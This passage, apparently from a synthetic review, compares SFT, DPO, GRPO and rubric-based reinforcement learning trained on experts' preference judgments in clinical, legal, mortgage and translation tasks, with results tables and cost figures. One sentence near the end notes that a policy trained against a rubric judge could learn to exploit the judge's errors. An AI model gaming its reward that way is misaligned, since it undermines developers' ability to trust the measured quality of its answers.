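*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) uses doctors' own replies as the rejected answers and more soothing versions of the same replies as the chosen ones. This suits a project whose only goal is a kinder tone, provided the rewriting leaves the medical advice unchanged. If the new versions tend to omit warnings, DPO will teach the model to omit them too.

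Experts play a larger part in *From Query to Counsel* (2026), which covers legal advice in China. Licensed lawyers reviewed the answers for accuracy, consistency and style. Each pair contains an answer they approved and one that a language model wrote to be subtly flawed. The developers excluded flaws that would be too easy to spot, such as misspelt names of laws. The labels are probably reliable because the lawyers checked the texts, but the model being trained may make different mistakes from those in the flawed answers.

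### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. They used the open models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with fewer than 5,000 training examples per task because a single hospital can rarely collect more. A rule produced the preference pairs in every task.

The clinical reasoning task used 4,095 questions from US medical licensing exams, with the answer options removed so that the model had to write its own answer. The exam's correct answer was the chosen answer, and a wrong option picked at random was the rejected one. For triage, one physician sorted patients' messages by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. The physician's category was chosen and the other one rejected, which gave 1,300 training examples. A simpler task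 was recognising urinary tract infections in 300 short case descriptions, using a fixed definition. For summaries of hospital stays, GPT-4 wrote 4,500 chosen summaries and the older Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones.

In the table, F1 combines the share of the model's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task and measure | Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
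|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning, accuracy | Llama 3 | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Who should reply, F1 | Llama 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Urgency, F1 | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Summaries, score out of 5 | Llama 3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Urinary infections, F1 | Llama 3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
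| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The gain in clinical reasoning is the most convincing result. Correct answers rose from 28% to 36% of 410 test questions, an increase of about 33. At least two physicians graded each answer, and they agreed on 97% of the questions. The rejected answers were random wrong options rather than the model's own mistakes. Many may still have been useful negatives, because exam writers design wrong options to be tempting.

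The summary scores are much weaker evidence because GPT-4 both wrote the chosen summaries and graded the results. A model could score higher by writing more like GPT-4, even if doctors didn't find its summaries more useful.

DPO did not improve results on urinary infections. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches simple associations between words, which are enough for a clearly defined task, while the contrast with wrong answers in DPO helps a model recognise more complex patterns. A simpler explanation is that the F1 scores after SFT were already 0.98 and 0.97, which left almost no room for improvement.

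The triage result is harder to explain. With only two categories, the right answer determines the wrong one, so the rejected answer adds no information. SFT and DPO therefore used the same verdicts, yet F1 for Llama 3 rose by 0.03 with SFT and by a further 0.16 with DPO. The DPO loss may make better use of the verdicts. But the DPO model also had a second round of training and tuning on the same messages, and a run with more SFT would have shown how much that contributed. For Mistral, DPO did not improve the urgency verdicts.

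These results support trying DPO after SFT on a complex clinical task, even with a few thousand examples. They provide little evidence about rankings, because no physician compared two model answers to make the training data. DPO also needed two to four times as much computing time as SFT. For summaries, 1,000 training steps took 160 minutes instead of 50 on one graphics processor, which most hospitals could afford.

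### A fertility clinic where DPO came third

Liu, Long and colleagues report a less favourable result in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2026). They used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The model was given a patient's test results and history, and had to explain its reasoning and then give the type of infertility, a diagnosis, a treatment, a drug regimen to stimulate the ovaries and a starting dose.

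They first ran SFT on OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, then separately applied DPO, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) and *in-context learning* to the resulting model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it needs no critic. For in-context learning, they added treatment guidelines to the prompt and left the parameters unchanged.

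According to the study's preprint (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), the chosen answer in each DPO pair was the plan in the patient's record, with reasoning that ChatGPT-4o wrote to fit it. The rejected answer was the SFT model's output for the same patient. The set contained 1,678 cases, most of them ones where the SFT model had made a mistake or tended to confuse similar treatments. Doctors picked 50 especially difficult cases by hand, but they did not rank any answers.

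The table shows results on 821 other patients. The figures are percentages, except for the dose.

| Measure | SFT | In-context learning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.6 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Treatment | 73.8 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| Drug regimen | 63.7 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| Average of these three | 76.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 87.5 | 87.2 | 41.3 | 89.4 |
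| Average error in starting dose (units) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the highest average accuracy, and DPO came third, slightly below the SFT model it started from. The differences in average accuracy were small. Even GRPO's 2.7-point gain over SFT in choosing the treatment was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The way the pairs were made may explain the fall in correct diagnoses from 87% to 41%. The researchers selected cases mainly by errors in the treatment and drug regimen. The SFT model usually got the diagnosis right, so most rejected answers probably contained a correct diagnosis worded differently from the record. At least 300 of them also had the right treatment and regimen. If so, DPO would have lowered the probability of correct diagnoses because of their wording, as it did in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments. The study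 of medical image models also found no gain in accuracy from such pairs.

Liu and colleagues also trained for longer on the same pairs, to check that they had not stopped too early. Accuracy on the treatment fell from 75% after one pass to 12% after two, and to 9% in a run of up to ten passes with early stopping based on validation loss. A model that recommended standard in vitro fertilisation to every test patient would have scored about 59%, so a score of 12% suggests that the model was no longer giving usable answers, not just that its judgment had gradually worsened. The 9% result also shows that validation loss was a poor guide to when to stop training.

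Two fertility specialists then judged answers to 100 cases without knowing which model had written them. They compared only the SFT and GRPO models, so the study includes no clinical assessment of DPO. On a scale of 1 to 5, SFT averaged 4.17 for reasoning and GRPO 4.08. For the feasibility of the treatment plan, SFT averaged 4.21 and GRPO 4.09. The preprint reported both differences as significant, with adjusted P values of 0.048 and 0.045, but the values in the journal version were 0.07 and 0.06.

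The specialists also chose the best of three answers, which were the SFT model's, the GRPO model's and the plan from the patient's record, with reasoning drafted by ChatGPT-4o and checked by specialists. They chose SFT in 51% of cases, GRPO in 26% and the recorded plan in 23%. One specialist preferred SFT to GRPO 78% of the time and the other only 54%, so the overall preference for SFT depends heavily on one person. Hallucinations, meaning statements that nothing in the record supported, were slightly more common with SFT (18.5%) than with GRPO (15%).

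Liu and colleagues call the contrast between automatic accuracy and the specialists' preference an "alignment paradox". GRPO's reward covered only the type of infertility, the treatment, the regimen and the dose, so training did not encourage the model to keep its reasoning clear. That makes their interpretation plausible, but it is still a hypothesis because there were two reviewers and the differences in the ratings were small. For hospitals, the lesson is that a model can improve on the answers a program checks without seeming better to the doctors who read its output.

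### Trials in which specialists judged the answers

In *Mortgage Language Model* (Jain, Ponnambalam and colleagues, 2025), specialists at Firstsource, an outsourcing company, rated model answers about mortgages. The developers paired higher-rated answers with lower-rated ones and filtered the pairs by the gap between their ratings. If they dropped the pairs with small gaps, the training data would contain few pairs with nearly equal ratings.

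One model was trained to answer questions and another to classify and summarise documents. Both came from Llama 3.1 8B after further training on 21 million tokens of mortgage documents. Each DPO run used a beta of 0.2 and made about one pass over its data in 18,000 steps of four pairs. This implies roughly 72,000 pairs, far more than most expert projects can collect.

Jain and colleagues report that 92.9% of the experts in the final evaluation preferred the new system's outputs to those of all four comparison models. They don't state how many experts took part, and 13 out of 14 would give the same percentage. Automatic measures were less one-sided. An AI judge gave the system's answers to questions an average of 4.09, compared with 4.0 for the standard Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The difference was larger for summaries, at 4.58 against 3.99.

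The developers built no version of the system without DPO, so nobody can tell how much the experts' ratings contributed. Their earlier model had learned from 29,000 questions and answers by SFT alone. The largest reported gain over that model, from 47.8% to 64.1% on multiple-choice questions about mortgages, could well come from the additional documents.

Translation offers a better test, because translators have long corrected machine output as part of their work. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of preference pairs from professional linguists. In some, the linguist's correction of a machine translation was chosen and the original rejected. Others came from earlier quality checks in which linguists had directly compared alternative translations. *Tower+* also used translation pairs labelled by automatic quality scores and general pairs labelled by a reward model.

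DPO gave little or no improvement in translation over the SFT model. A variant called *weighted preference optimisation* (WPO) worked better, and the developers used it for all their models. WPO gives more weight to pairs that the model being trained would be likely to produce. Many of the general pairs came from other models, so WPO's better results fit the evidence that training on improbable answers wastes effort or does harm. They also show that a change in the loss can matter more than having professional judgments in the data. They don't show that linguists' judgments are useless for DPO, since these were only part of the mixture and the developers don't state how many pairs came from linguists.

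Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, studied corrections alone. They cite earlier evidence that people judge translations less reliably when choosing between two versions than when rating them on a five-point scale. Corrections avoid this problem because the editor writes the new version to improve on the old one. Preference training on pairs of original and corrected translations made the model's output more like the editors' text and less like typical machine translation. Results were best when SFT on the corrected translations came first. This supports having pharmacists correct a wrong dose and using the corrected answer for both SFT and DPO.

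The clearest gain from specialists' choices is still the one in *MentalHospital*, though its models only scored other models' work.

### SFT on the best answer

The simplest way to use expert-ranked answers is to run SFT on the top one and ignore the others. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) gives the usual objection, that SFT trains a model towards a single reference translation, while preference training can also use small differences between alternatives.

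In *RGPO*, Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared three training methods on medical questions. Gemma 2B, a small open model, wrote five chains of reasoning for each question. Language models, not clinicians, scored the chains for coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy, and the researchers kept the best four as a ranked list. SFT used the best chain, DPO used pairs of good and bad chains, and RGPO, the researchers' own method, used the ranking.

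Before training, the developers also removed or improved poor chains, using a score that multiplies the ratings for the three criteria. Multiplying prevents an answer from making up for wrong facts by being thorough and concise. For example, an answer rated 0.9 for coverage, 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for avoiding redundancy has an average of 0.67, but the product is only 0.16, well below the required 0.6.

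The table shows percentage accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, and on exam questions from MedQA.

| Training | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best chain | 55.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT on the best chain, after filtering | 57.4 | 37.1 |
| Ranking, without filtering | 56.1 | 35.2 |
| DPO, after filtering | 59.9 | 38.3 |
| RGPO (ranking, after filtering) | 60.2 | 42.4 |

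With filtered data, DPO beat SFT by 2.5 points on PubMedQA and 1.2 on MedQA. These gains are modest, given that RGPO's results varied by about 1.5 points between runs. RGPO's advantage over DPO was negligible on PubMedQA and about four points on MedQA. Without filtering, training on the ranking was hardly better than SFT on one test and worse on the other. In this experiment, the quality of the candidates mattered at least as much as using the full ranking.

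RGPO differs from DPO in more than the number of answers it compares. It averages a pairwise loss over all pairs and adds a reward that falls in equal steps from first place to last. For four answers, the rewards are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are in the same proportions as the weights the answers get at the first training step when training on all six pairs. RGPO also measures the KL divergence separately instead of building the reference model into the margin. Some of the four points may come from these differences.

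Across the trials, SFT was as good as DPO at recognising urinary infections, about as good at translation, and better on average in the fertility clinic. DPO did better at exam-style reasoning and at deciding who should reply to a message. One reason may be that a good answer to copy is often enough when the task has a clear format or definition, while comparisons help more when the model keeps choosing plausible wrong answers. If flawed preference pairs caused the fertility result, it would not be evidence against DPO on real rankings.

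### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A hospital could instead use the pharmacists' rankings in the older method, which trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning. None of these specialist trials compares that method with DPO on the same expert judgments. GRPO did beat DPO on average accuracy in the fertility clinic, but its reward came from a program that compared the answer with the patient's record. The advantage of reinforcement learning where such a check exists is not evidence of its value for questions only an expert can judge.

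In the *Tower+* project, Rei and colleagues also used translation preferences in a final stage of reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model compared two translations, explained its assessment and chose one, and it received a reward if it chose the one labelled as better. This stage did not measurably improve translation. The model seemed to get better at following formatting instructions, but the gain disappeared after the researchers removed badly written prompts from the training data.

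DPO can also train a model to judge answers instead of writing them, since the policy's probabilities can be used to score any answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses this method to check whether legal answers keep to their sources. Its legal dataset has 940 training pairs and 156 test pairs, and includes questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. With pairs from a general benchmark, DPO made Ministral-8B better at judging whether an answer was faithful to its source, complete, or right to refuse.

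A hospital could use such a judge to rank new candidate answers between the pharmacists' review sessions, or to hold back doubtful answers before a doctor sees them. A judge is also easier to test than a model that writes answers, because the developers only need to compare its choices with pharmacists' choices on new pairs. With 156 test pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

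### Turning comparisons into rubrics

A *rubric* lists the points that a good answer to a particular question should cover, and can record the reasons that a ranking leaves out. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, turned physicians' choices into rubrics and used these as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Researchers collected 7,034 medical questions from public datasets, each with two model answers and a user's verdict on which was better. Three physicians then judged every pair. All three agreed on 55% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs on average. If all the disagreement were random error, this would imply a flip rate of about 18%. Each physician matched the original users' verdicts only 60% to 64% of the time. This is a good reason not to substitute the public's preferences on medical questions for clinicians'.

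GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 points from the question, both answers and the majority's choice. One physician corrected the draft, a second checked the changes, and they repeated this until both agreed. About 75% of the rubrics needed only one round. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, using a larger Qwen model to judge how far each new answer satisfied the rubric.

Lyu and colleagues also condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, grouped by features such as urgency and how much the user knows about medicine. GPT-5.1 could use these principles to write a rubric for any new question. The table compares the versions on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with its own rubrics, and on two parts of LLMEval-Med, another medical test.

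| Source of the rubrics | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| General principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| General principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

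Most of the gain on the hard questions came with the uncorrected drafts. These already contained some expert judgment, since GPT-5.1 was told which answer the physicians preferred. The study doesn't include a run with drafts based on the users' verdicts, which would have measured the value of the physicians' choices. The physicians' corrections added 1.7 points on the hard questions and 4.1 on HealthBench as a whole, while the safety score fell by 3.6. The general principles did about as well as individually corrected rubrics, but they depended on the physicians correcting those rubrics first.

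The tests probably favour this method, because HealthBench scores answers with rubrics and training on rubrics resembles practice for the test. After training with the corrected rubrics, the model's creative writing score on Arena-Hard also rose from 13 to 55. Medical knowledge can't explain that, so the training must have changed the model's writing more generally.

SFT did poorly in the same project. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 9,000 model answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions, with the official rubrics in view, and trained the same Qwen model on them. Its score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 other questions. This pilot didn't test SFT on physicians' preferred answers, because it used different questions and far more detailed guidance than a ranking provides. *ClinAlign* shows that rubrics can make clinicians' comparisons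 useful for training, but it didn't include a DPO run, so it leaves open whether rubrics work better than DPO would on the same 7,034 pairs.

Unlike a preference pair, a rubric can reward an answer that is better than both originals. It also specifies the point that matters, so length and layout should influence the reward less. But the reward depends on the model that applies the rubric. The Qwen judge agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts on individual rubric points 88% of the time, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning could learn to exploit the remaining errors.

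The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly five and a half minutes and $2 per question. If that total includes the three initial verdicts as well as the corrections and checks, each physician spent only about a minute on each step. A pharmacist who has to look up a dose would need longer. But a hospital may not need thousands of rubrics. With the amount of computing held fixed, results improved as the number of different questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, but the largest gains came before 5,000.

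A hospital could test, at little extra cost, whether DPO on rankings or reinforcement learning on rubrics works better in its own field. Its pharmacists would rank the answers to a few hundred prompts, then correct a drafted rubric for each prompt. The developers could then train one copy of the SFT model with each method. Pharmacists who took no part in the ranking would compare the two models' answers to new questions.
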